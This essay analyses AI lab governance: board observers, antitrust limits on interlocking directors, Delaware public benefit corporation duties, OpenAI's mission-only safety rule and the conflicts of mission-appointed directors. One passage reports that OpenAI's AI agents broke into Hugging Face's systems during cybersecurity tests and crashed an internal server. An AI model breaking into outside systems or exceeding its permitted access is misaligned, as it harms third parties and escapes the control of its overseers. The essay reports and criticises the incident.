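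Cowen describes the boardroom more realistically, but Hardiman's reading of section 11 is easier to defend. People need to know beforehand whether they face such severe liability, and almost anyone who speaks to a board "may" influence it. Still, it is uncomfortable that, under his reasoning, the observers' loyalty to someone other than the stockholders helped them escape responsibility to those stockholders.

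The ruling covers only one kind of claim. Hardiman listed several other securities laws that might make an observer liable, including the general ban on fraud, and said the title of observer would not protect someone if the document gave them a director's powers. But the ruling can still spare an observer from large claims. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of shares in its listing, and section 11 exposes everyone who was a director at the time, including Razavi, to claims over errors in the registration statement. An observer from Spark would probably not have faced those claims.

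### Why investors choose the role

Packin and Alon-Beck worked with the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body, to survey the finance chiefs of 147 venture funds in late 2023. They found that 82% of the funds used observers in at least one company, including all of those managing more than $500 million. They warn that their surveys drew on small, self-selected samples. The 82% also doesn't measure how many start-ups have an observer, because a fund with forty investments and a single observer would count as a user.

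The largest funds gave "information depth without fiduciary drag" as a main advantage of observer seats. A fund can follow a company closely without exposing its partner to the lawsuits directors face, and the company can keep its board small. *Board Observers*, by Galante, Porter and Smith, describes the role as a common compromise when a company is wary of giving an investor a formal seat.

In *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Packin and Alon-Beck give further, regulatory reasons for an investor to appoint an observer rather than a director. A fund that manages pension money may want to limit its duties under federal pension law. A foreign investor may hope to avoid objections from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews deals for national security risks, although the committee has tried to limit this use of observers.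 A company that invests in a competitor may worry about antitrust law.

### Microsoft's and Apple's seats at OpenAI

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI only minutes before the public did. When he returned in November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board. Musk's lawsuit alleges that Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president responsible for partnerships, held the role until July 2024, according to the DOJ and FTC's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

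The seat would have prevented another such surprise, but it also let Microsoft watch a competitor from the inside. Packin and Alon-Beck noted that the observer could pass on what she heard at OpenAI's meetings, and that Microsoft hired Suleyman and his team from Inflection while it held the seat. A Microsoft executive serving as a full director would have owed OpenAI loyalty throughout. Templeton's obligations depended on her agreement with OpenAI, and neither company seems to have published its terms. Nothing public shows that she misused any information.

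In July 2024 Microsoft told OpenAI that it was giving up its observer seat immediately. It said the new board had made good progress over eight months, so Microsoft's limited role was no longer necessary. In *Board Observers*, Packin and Alon-Beck attribute the departure to regulatory scrutiny. Competition authorities in Brussels, London and Washington were all looking at Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, since a seat Microsoft no longer needed would hardly have been worth the legal risk.

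Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that Phil Schiller, the head of the App Store, would fill a similar seat for Apple. Apple had just agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices. After Microsoft withdrew, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take the seat. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners such as Microsoft and Apple, and with its investors Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures.

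At a partners' meeting, OpenAI chooses what to disclose, usually after it has made a decision, whereas a board observer hears the directors' doubts before they decide. When a lab's strategic backer is also a competitor, the meeting is safer because it does not depend on the backer's restraint.

### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law of 1914, forbids a person to "serve as a director or officer in any two corporations" that compete with each other. Nobody has to prove that the overlap did any harm. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for competitors to coordinate decisions or exchange secrets through a shared director.

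The ban has exceptions for small companies and small overlaps. According to the DOJ and FTC, the thresholds in January 2025 limited it to companies with more than about $48.6 million in capital and retained profits. It also did not apply if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million or 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales were below 4% of its total sales. The government adjusts the dollar amounts every year.

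Section 8's 2% exception can exempt a very large competitor. Suppose a cloud company has $250 billion in annual sales, including $4 billion from AI models that compete with a lab's. Those models account for 1.6% of its sales, so section 8 would not stop one of its directors from joining the lab's board, even if $4 billion were more than the lab's entire revenue.

The text of section 8 covers directors and officers, and an observer is neither. In January 2025 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce section 8, argued in Musk's case against OpenAI that the form of the relationship should not matter. Musk had complained about Templeton's role and Hoffman's seats on both boards. The agencies cited *Square D v. Schneider* (1991), in which a federal judge refused to let a company avoid the ban by giving its agents on a competitor's board a different title.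 Packin and Alon-Beck read the filing to mean that observers may count as directors in some circumstances.

The agencies also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim, because the company might do the same thing again and still has any competitive information it learned. The Justice Department had acted on a similar view a few weeks earlier, when the Chinese technology company Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at the game developer Epic Games while under the department's scrutiny.

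The filing is the agencies' legal argument, not a court's ruling, and they took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true. Section 8 is also harder to apply to Templeton because the allegations describe her as a Microsoft vice-president, not a Microsoft director. A court would have to count her as an officer or treat Microsoft itself as serving on OpenAI's board through her.

The agencies filed their argument ten days before a change of administration, but it had support beyond the outgoing officials. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the filing together with his fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He objected only to a separate argument about unfair competition, and he became the FTC's chairman later that month. In spring 2026, Packin and Alon-Beck still relied on the filing for the agencies' position. The 2026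 trial concerned Musk's other claims, so it did not settle whether section 8 applies to observers.

### Whether an observer is less compromised than a director

An observer is arguably less compromised than an appointed director. A director who works for a lab's cloud supplier owes loyalty to both companies, while an observer who works for the supplier normally owes it only to her employer. The directors know this, so they can discount her advice, and she has no vote.

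Packin and Alon-Beck add that observers may ask awkward questions more freely because they have less to fear from lawsuits. They propose an "impact observer" who would warn a board when it drifts from its stated mission. In one of their surveys, most of the roughly dozen lawyers and investors expected such an observer to notice problems sooner than the directors would, though a few feared "green window-dressing". The survey shows some interest in the idea, but it had too few respondents to establish that the idea works.

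A single vote often matters little, although the case for the observer rests mainly on the danger of the vote. On a seven-member board, one director decides the result only when the other six split evenly, but an investor can use information from every meeting. Replacing an investor's director with an observer therefore removes a power that the investor seldom needs, along with a duty that protects the company all the time.

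An observer can also influence a decision without speaking at the meeting. In Kellblog's *The Proper Role of the Board Observer*, an experienced observer recommends sending the chief executive questions beforehand and following up in conversation afterwards, which he often finds more effective than saying much in the boardroom. A good adviser works this way, but the directors may never hear the advice, in which case they cannot discount it.

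Evidence from listed companies suggests that observers are weaker than this argument implies. Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala's *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) examines the filings American investors make when they buy a large stake to influence a company. When a filing announced that an activist could appoint an observer, the company's share price did worse than it otherwise would have. In later years, companies with observers were less likely to attract a takeover and more likely to close or leave the stock exchange. They also tended to become less profitable.

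The share-price effect could arise because activists accept observer seats at companies that are already in trouble. To account for this, Lee and Muthyala used activists' locations, since those based in regions with many securities lawsuits have more reason to avoid a director's liability. The effect remained. Their method assumes that an activist's home region affects the result only through the choice of an observer seat over a directorship, which may not hold if different kinds of fund cluster in different places.

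If these activists' observers had little influence, that supports the first half of the claim, that an observer does less damage than a director. But an activist wants to change how management behaves, and once it has accepted a seat without a vote, it has little other leverage. A cloud supplier also has the lab's computing contract, and its observer could have little influence in the boardroom and still bring back information worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the next negotiation.

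### Contract terms that narrow the gap

In the earlier example, a director breached her duty of loyalty by leaking information to her employer, a cloud company, which cost the lab $400 million. If an observer with no confidentiality agreement had leaked the same information, the lab might have had no claim against the observer.

A confidentiality clause would let the lab sue over a leak. The clause should bind both the cloud company and the employee it sends as an observer, forbid the company to use the information in its own business, and continue after the seat ends. If the cloud company signs, the lab can sue a business that can pay $400 million, which a disloyal director probably could not. The lab would still have to prove that the leak caused its loss.

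Excluding an observer from a discussion is more reliable because she cannot pass on what she did not hear. The National Venture Capital Association's model clause, which many start-ups adapt, lets a company exclude an observer to protect legal advice or trade secrets, to avoid a conflict of interest, or because her investor is a competitor. Legal advice needs particular care because observers do not share in the company's attorney-client privilege, so a company that lets one hear its lawyers' advice may be unable to keep that advice out of court. Excluding an observer is simpler than excluding a director, but the lab must still recognise the conflict before the discussion begins.

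The model clause also requires an observer to "act in a fiduciary manner" with respect to the information she receives. This covers how she handles the lab's secrets, but not whether her advice is good for the lab. She could keep every paper confidential and still urge an early release because her employer would profit from it.

To cover the observer's advice, the lab would need a clause requiring her to act in its best interests whenever she takes part in its meetings. The retired engineer from the earlier example could easily sign this, but the cloud company's own employee would then owe loyalty to both the lab and her employer, as a director in her position would. She could sign only if her employer agreed to let her advise against its interests. Even then, the lab could only sue for breach of contract, and it would have to show that her advice was disloyal and not just mistaken.

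A backer that will not accept such a clause can still have an observer who listens and answers questions but does not join the debate. Packin and Alon-Beck recommend limiting observers to listening and advising, mainly to keep them from becoming shadow directors. A lab could go further and require an observer to give any advice to its chief executive in writing, with a copy to every director. The directors could then judge the advice knowing whom the observer works for.

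## How a public mission changes the duty

An appointed director of an ordinary Delaware corporation serves the company by making it more valuable to its stockholders. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI Group, she must also weigh the interests of people who own no stock. These rules are in *Public Benefit Corporations*, a subchapter of Delaware's corporation law, and apply to every director, whoever appointed her.

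### The three-way balance

Under section 365(a), the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter.

The interests of people materially affected by a company's conduct can conflict with its stated public benefit. Suppose a lab's new model would put thousands of translators out of work but help doctors treat patients who don't speak their language. Releasing it would harm the translators but might still serve a mission of benefiting humanity. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance both interests with stockholders' financial interests, but it does not rank or weight the three. A board could spend $100 million helping the translators find new work, or spend nothing, and claim in either case to have struck a balance.

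A director chosen by an investor cannot leave the mission to colleagues chosen by a trust or foundation. At Anthropic, Razavi and the four directors elected by the Trust have the same duty to weigh both the mission and the stockholders' financial interests.

### Protection for informed, disinterested directors

Section 365(b) makes the balance a director strikes hard to challenge. It treats her as having met her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

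The Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Cook had to decide whether a board had sold control of a student lender too cheaply (*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, 2026). *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, identifies the ruling as the court's first on such companies.

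MPower Financing lends to international students. The terms of its own debt required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was struggling to raise the money. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock. They offered $20 million more if they could convert the old debt into stock at a low price, which would raise their combined stake to nearly 85%.

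Tilden Park had two designees on MPower's board, and both recused themselves from the first vote on the offer. The board then gave the decision to a committee of three disinterested directors, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser. Stockholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Some of those stockholders sued, complaining that the committee's adviser had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

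Cook dismissed the case. The stockholders had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Cook left open whether a court should look more strictly at how directors informed themselves when control of a company changes hands. Even on the stricter test, he thought, a stockholder would have to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests they had to balance, and these stockholders had complained only about the price. As for sound judgment, he required the stockholders to show that MPower had received essentially nothing in return, but it had received cash it urgently needed.

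An AI lab's stockholder might have a better complaint than MPower's did if the minutes showed that the board had approved a release after a briefing on revenue alone. An investor's director who wants the section's protection should therefore ask the safety staff how an accident could harm people outside the lab, even if she expects to disagree with their answer.

The protection applies to each director separately. When the board votes on releasing a model, a director who is a professor with no stake in the lab's cloud supplier could be protected, while a director employed by that supplier probably would not be. The employee would not automatically be liable, because a court would apply the ordinary tests for conflicted directors.

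A director who meets the conditions has legally done nothing wrong. Section 144, by contrast, only stops a court from blocking a transaction or awarding damages because of a director's conflict. The difference helped the two funds, which the stockholders had accused of helping the committee breach its duties. Since there was no breach, the funds could not have assisted one. An investor that presses a lab's board to release a model early could use the same defence.

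Cook also held that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, need not seek the highest price when they sell control. Suppose one buyer offers $62 billion for a lab and plans to disband its safety team, while another offers $60 billion and would keep the team. A venture fund's director may argue for the higher bid, but she cannot tell her colleagues that the law obliges them to take it.

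### Directors who own stock

A director who owns stock in a public benefit corporation has a personal interest in the stockholders' side of the balance. If she holds $20 million of a lab's stock, a delay that lowers the share price by 1% costs her $200,000. Under section 365(c), her stock does not by itself give her a conflict of interest when she weighs the balance, unless it would give her one at an ordinary corporation. Without this rule, most directors of labs that pay in stock would have a conflict in most votes on safety.

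The exception matters for venture investors because section 365(c) would not excuse a conflict like the one in Trados, where the directors' funds held preferred stock, which gave them a reason to favour a quick sale. The section also doesn't cover a fund partner's duties to her fund or a supplier's profit from selling computing power, since neither is an interest in the lab's stock.

Section 365(c) also limits a director's liability for ignoring the mission. If she has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when a court decides whether the charter releases her from damages. A lab's charter could set a stricter rule, but without one, a disinterested director who never considered the public would probably owe no damages.

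The section applies "in the absence of a conflict of interest", and Cook raised but did not answer the question of whether this refers to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board. On the second reading, a single conflicted director could put her colleagues' protection in doubt even if she had recused herself.

### Who can sue

Directors must weigh the public's interests, but they do not owe that duty to the public. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit rules give directors no duty to people outside the company, however badly its conduct affects them. Similarly, if a builder promises a school that he will fence off a pit, the fence is there for the children, but only the school can sue him for breaking the promise.

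People harmed by an AI model may be able to sue the lab under ordinary tort law, but they cannot sue its directors for poorly balancing investors' interests against the public mission.

Stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, but section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

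| Company | Value of the company | Minimum holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| A private lab | $60bn | $1.2bn |
| OpenAI Group at its restructuring | About $500bn | About $10bn |
| Anthropic at its listing | About $1.5tn | $2m |

Before Anthropic listed, a stockholder worried about safety would have needed a very large stake or many allies to sue. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares were enough. A charity could buy that many, but in a derivative suit (one brought on the company's behalf) it would also need to have owned stock when the board made the decision, so buying shares after a reckless release would be too late.

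Most stockholders have little reason to sue a board for neglecting the public, because they gain from a profitable release as long as nothing goes wrong. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its mission. Stockholders can use this report to question directors, but the law does not require the company to publish it.

### OpenAI's rule on safety and security

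A public benefit corporation's directors need not put its mission first unless its charter says they must. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, warned the attorneys general of Delaware and California about this in May 2025. Both were reviewing the plans because the law gives them oversight of charities. In October they agreed not to object, in return for commitments that included a stricter duty for OpenAI Group's directors.

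Under a rule in OpenAI Group's charter, also recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors deciding safety and security issues must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On all other issues, such as office leases, they balance these interests in the usual way.

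The legal basis for OpenAI's rule is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter vary the board's usual power to run the company. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a clause like it. It is also uncertain whether section 365(b) would protect a director who broke the rule, since that section covers decisions that require directors to balance interests, and the rule removes that requirement.

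No OpenAI investor has a right to appoint directors, but the rule would apply if the OpenAI Foundation ever chose a partner at an investor's fund as a director. The ordinary duty of loyalty would already require her to set aside her fund's interests. On a question of safety, she would also have to set aside the financial interests of every other stockholder, including OpenAI's employees. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* describes this as a duty to ignore investors entirely.

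The rule does not necessarily bar directors from considering money. Just as directors of an ordinary corporation may help outsiders when this benefits stockholders, a director of OpenAI Group could presumably consider revenue as a means of serving the mission. She might argue that an extra $1 billion would pay for safety research, or that a higher share price would let the Foundation, whose stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, give more to charity. An investor's director who wanted an early release would have a strong incentive to make such arguments.

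### What counts as safety and security

The rule's scope depends on which decisions "safety and security" covers. The memorandum does not define the phrase, except to include all decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the company board's decisions on the same matters. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so the rule should cover the release of a model with known dangers.

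Other decisions are less clear. A board that sets a launch date in its annual budget is making a financial decision, but it is also deciding how long the safety staff may spend on tests. If the rule covered only the final approval, directors could weigh profit when setting the date and then feel great pressure to meet it. A director who wants profit to count would do better to argue that the budget is a business matter than to oppose the rule openly.

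In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain welcomed the rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. A company could obey the rule in its own laboratories while paying lobbyists to weaken safety laws. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had still not published its interpretation of the phrase.

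### How the rule is enforced

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI Group. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a director of the Foundation but not of the company, whose board meetings he may attend as an observer. Unlike Microsoft's former observer, he represents a body that can block a release the company's directors are planning.

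Kolter testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, but without knowing how long the delays lasted or what they cost, we cannot tell whether it has ever forced the company to give up much profit.

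The two attorneys general can act if the committee does not. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their duties, for example by failing to stop a dangerous release. Disputes under California's agreement go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and train people who sit on both boards in their duties on each.

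The attorneys general's authority over charities reaches the company mainly through the Foundation, so the overlap between the two boards is a weakness. Directors who sit on both would have to judge whether they had broken the rule themselves. The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have a second person, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board, but it had not named one by September 2026.

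Investors also have some power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's stock can remove its directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% at the restructuring, so the other holders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining stock to remove a director without its support. Investors could remove a director for putting safety first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement, so they could not install someone who would put profit first.

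Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests a few days after agents crashed an internal server.

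These look like poor safety decisions, but they are weak evidence that anyone broke the rule. The rule governs what directors may consider, and nothing public shows that the company's board made these decisions or weighed profits against safety. A director can consider only the mission and still misjudge a risk. The rule is difficult to enforce because a court or an attorney general would have to find out what directors considered.

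The attorneys general could also agree to relax the terms. Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure prevented it from going public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

### Anthropic's balance

Anthropic relies on the ordinary three-way balance. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes no separate rule for safety. It explains the founders' reasoning that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If that is right, a rule against considering profit could damage the mission. But the same reasoning gives an investor's director a respectable argument for almost any early release, since she can say that Anthropic would lose its influence over safety if it fell behind a rival.

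Anthropic kept the public benefit form when it went public. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed how that form would work alongside the Trust and the company's unusual classes of stock.

### The release vote at a smaller lab

The earlier vote on delaying a release shows how far these duties differ. At the lab worth $60 billion, a delay costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. On average, that leaves the lab $0.4 billion worse off and outsiders $5 billion better off.

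| Type of company | What the director must consider | Delay | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The value of the lab to its stockholders | A breach, if she does it for outsiders' sake | Required |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders, people affected and the mission | Permitted | Permitted |
| OpenAI Group | The mission alone | Required | A breach |

At an ordinary corporation, a director who accepts these figures should vote to release. A court would rarely punish her for voting to delay, because she could say that an accident might hurt the lab more than the figures suggest. But she would have to justify the delay by stockholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist defended a measure against eBay, a minority stockholder, partly as protecting the site's public-service culture. The Court of Chancery struck the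 measure down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders.

At a public benefit corporation, the same director can openly say that $5 billion of expected harm to others matters more than $0.4 billion to the lab. She can also vote to release. If she is informed and disinterested, section 365(b) should protect her either way.

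Under OpenAI's rule she must vote to delay, because the $0.4 billion no longer counts. But the figures include no harm to outsiders from waiting. If the model would help doctors find cancers earlier, a three-month delay would harm the people the mission is supposed to benefit. If that harm exceeded $5 billion, the rule would require her to vote for release. Unless directors count this harm, the rule would favour another round of tests whenever the tests reduced the risk at all, and the lab might never release anything.

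The supplier's employee on the board is also in a different position at each company. At the original lab, loyalty to the company required her to vote for delay, while her employer wanted a release. If the smaller lab is an ordinary corporation, a release serves both the company and her employer, so she can be loyal to both. If it is a public benefit corporation, her employer's $2 billion in cloud profit gives her a reason to undervalue the harm to outsiders, so her conflict matters again.

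### Whether balancing constrains anyone

Critics of balancing argue that it lets an investor's director justify any vote. The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made a general form of this argument in 1991, writing that a manager with two masters answers to neither. A director who is a partner at the fund and wants to release a model can cite stockholders' returns, the customers waiting for it, or the danger of letting a less careful rival get ahead. If her fund would gain from a delay, she can cite the risk of an accident. Nobody can prove that she weighed these interests wrongly, because section 365(a) doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

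*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic, reports similar doubts among legal scholars. Outsiders cannot sue, and when stockholders sue, courts defer to the board. Some scholars consider the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already lets directors of ordinary corporations help other people if they can connect that help to profit.

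But balancing takes away a director's best excuse for releasing the model. At an ordinary corporation worth $60 billion, she can say that she would like to wait but that her duty to stockholders forbids it. At a public benefit corporation, she has to defend the release on its merits. That is difficult because she would have to value a dollar of harm to outsiders at less than eight cents of the lab's money, since the $0.4 billion at stake for the lab is 8% of the $5 billion in harm to outsiders.

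At the ordinary corporation, delay is worthwhile only if the tests remove at least about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% risk, so the director should vote to release even if she trusts the safety staff's estimate of one point. If she gives everyone's dollars equal weight, delay is better whenever the tests remove more than about 0.18 points. She could still dispute the staff's estimate, but to justify release she would have to argue that they had overestimated the benefit of their tests more than fivefold, and other directors would probably ask for her evidence.

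A duty to balance stockholders' interests against the public's does little to restrain a director who cares only about her fund, because a court will seldom question her stated reasons. But it lets a director who wants to protect the public do so without pretending to act for the stockholders. How much this matters depends on who else is on the board. If investors chose every director, there might be nobody to challenge a poor argument for release. If a trust or foundation chose most of them, an investor's director would have to persuade people who had no fund to please, and it would matter a good deal that she could no longer claim her duty to stockholders required release.

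### How directors choose

If the law lets directors decide how to balance competing interests, their own values may determine the result. Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv tested this in a study published in 2011. They surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies, and several hundred replied. Each read short stories, based on well-known court cases, in which a board had to choose between shareholders and another group, such as employees. They also answered a standard psychological questionnaire about their values.

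People who valued achievement, power and independence of thought sided with shareholders more often, while those who put more weight on universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare, did so less often. Adams, Licht and Sagiv concluded that directors bring fairly consistent attitudes to such choices, rather than simply working out each answer from the law or the facts.

The study has limits as a guide to AI labs. It cannot establish that the directors' values caused their choices, and directors answering a questionnaire face no pressure from a fund waiting for its money. The vignettes also concerned ordinary companies, where the stakes on the other side of the choice were much smaller than a catastrophe affecting millions of people.

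Even so, the results suggest that an investor can influence how a lab balances profit against its mission without instructing the director it appoints. A venture firm will often choose a partner or a former founder who has succeeded by pursuing growth. She may owe the firm nothing, keep the lab's secrets and weigh the mission sincerely, and still give profit more weight than most of the public would. The conflict rules would not cover this, since a director's values are not a financial interest or a tie to anyone else.

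## Directors appointed to protect the mission

A foundation or trust can influence a lab in the same way, by choosing directors who already worry about accidents. Its trustees might also want to tell those directors how to vote. An investor isn't allowed to do that, but the trustees could argue for an exception because they want to protect the public, while the investor wants to make money. Whether they deserve one matters most at OpenAI and Anthropic, where mission appointees (directors whom a donor, foundation or trust chose to protect the mission) hold most or all of the seats.

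### Whether a trust may give orders

The case against an exception goes like this:

1. A fund may not tell its director how to vote, because the company and all its stockholders rely on her own judgment.
2. They rely on a mission appointee's judgment in the same way.
3. A trust or foundation is a separate body from the company, as a fund is, and its trustees can be wrong about what the company should do.
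4. Nothing else about a trust or foundation entitles it to give orders.
5. So it may not tell its director how to vote either.

The first two premises follow from the law on directors' duties, which is the same no matter who appointed the director. The third is hard to deny. Anyone arguing for an exception has to dispute the fourth. They could point to the appointor's lack of a financial stake, the mission's place in the charter, or the appointor's power to remove the director.

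Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company. This is a good reason to trust its trustees' advice more than a cloud supplier's, but disinterested people also make mistakes. Suppose the trustees tell a director of the $60 billion lab to vote for three more months of tests. She thinks the tests would reduce the risk of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, saving the lab and outsiders a combined $0.56 billion, while the delay would cost $1 billion. If she votes for the tests only because the trustees told her to, the company loses her judgment, just as it would if a fund had told her how to vote.

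The charter provides a better argument. A mission appointee who pursues the mission is pursuing the company's stated purpose, whereas a supplier's profit on cloud services is not part of that purpose. But this argument supports loyalty to the mission, not to the trustees' opinion of what it requires. At a public benefit corporation, an investor's director can make a similar claim, because the interests she must balance include stockholders' financial interests.

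A lab can give an outside body the power to make certain decisions itself. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's directors disagree. The committee members are then responsible for that decision, and no director has to vote against her own judgment. An investor with a contractual veto has the same kind of power, so this arrangement is not an exception for missions either.

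The power of removal comes closest to a power to give orders. If trustees tell a director that they will replace her unless she votes for delay, she may feel she has to comply. She is still legally free to vote against the delay, and she should if she thinks it is wrong, even if she loses her seat. The trustees may then elect someone who sincerely agrees with them. They can eventually get the result they want without anyone obeying an order, but so can an investor with the votes to fill a seat. A mission appointee with no other tie to the trust is in some ways freer than a fund partner, who might lose her job as well as her seat.

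So the fourth premise still holds. The differences affect how much weight a director should give her appointor's advice, but none of them allows her to follow the appointor's instructions.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a charity without investors. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's work on safety and expected that influence to matter more than the money.

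Open Philanthropy owned no part of OpenAI and could not profit from it. It also had no formal power over Karnofsky's seat, because OpenAI's directors elected and removed one another under the 2017 certificate of incorporation, as Fried and Reiter found. Karnofsky still had two organisations to serve. If OpenAI had asked for another $30 million, he would have been serving both the applicant and the funder.

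Karnofsky also had personal ties to OpenAI's staff, which Open Philanthropy disclosed on its page about the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let outsiders judge the grant, but it did not make Karnofsky disinterested. Under Delaware's tests for stockholder companies, he would have had a conflict in voting on Dario Amodei's pay, even though Open Philanthropy had no financial interest in the result.

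Karnofsky left the board in 2021. That year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, founded Anthropic with her brother and other former OpenAI employees. If he had stayed, he would have been on the board while his family had a large financial interest in a competitor. A donor with nothing to gain can therefore choose a director who later acquires a stake through someone else, and a board that checks only the donor's finances would miss that stake.

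### One loyalty or two at the OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, every director of OpenAI Group was also a director of the Foundation, and only one Foundation director did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI explained that it wanted the mission and commercial success to advance together and to avoid "fragmented governance".

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is also the Foundation's only purpose. These directors' loyalties to the two organisations should therefore not conflict on such matters.

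On other matters, the directors owe loyalty to both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation may want the company to pay out cash for grants, while the company may want to spend it on chips. Both uses could serve the mission, but as company directors they must also weigh the interests of Microsoft, employees and other investors, who together owned 74% of the company at the restructuring.

The Foundation has a 26% stake in the company and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the company reaches a set valuation. Fried and Reiter point out that the company's profits increase the sum Foundation directors can give to causes they favour, which may make them less willing to sacrifice profit.

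Suppose the Foundation owned 26% of the smaller lab, where a delay leaves the lab $0.4 billion worse off on average and outsiders $5 billion better off. The Foundation's share of the loss would be about $0.1 billion. A director who thought only about grants would vote for release, but one who thought about the whole mission would vote for delay unless she believed that a dollar of grants did nearly fifty times as much good as preventing a dollar of harm. The stake therefore gives a director only a weak reason to favour release, if she is honest about the figures.

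The overlap is more worrying for supervision than for loyalty, because directors who sit on both boards have to judge their own decisions.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano, who once shared a house with Karnofsky, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. His statement mentions only the nonprofit, so he may be the second Foundation-only director the attorneys general required. A director who sits only on the nonprofit's board does not have to review votes he cast on the company's board.

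*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These opinions are not a conflict of interest. The Foundation's directors presumably knew his views when they chose him, and they do not need to instruct him to take safety seriously.

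Christiano also has a role in the US government, where he has reportedly promised to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. When he faced a similar problem in 2024, he resigned instead. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and TIME reported that he left before taking a job at the government's new AI Safety Institute.

Christiano's employer, unlike Karnofsky's, has public duties towards every lab. Recusal in government should stop him from favouring OpenAI there, but it does not cover his work on the Foundation's board. If he learned something confidential about a rival's model through his government work, he could not use it for OpenAI, but he would still know it. If OpenAI were negotiating with his agency, he would have to step aside at OpenAI as well. He has no obvious financial reason to favour either side, but he could still be unable to meet his duties to both.

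### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they choose

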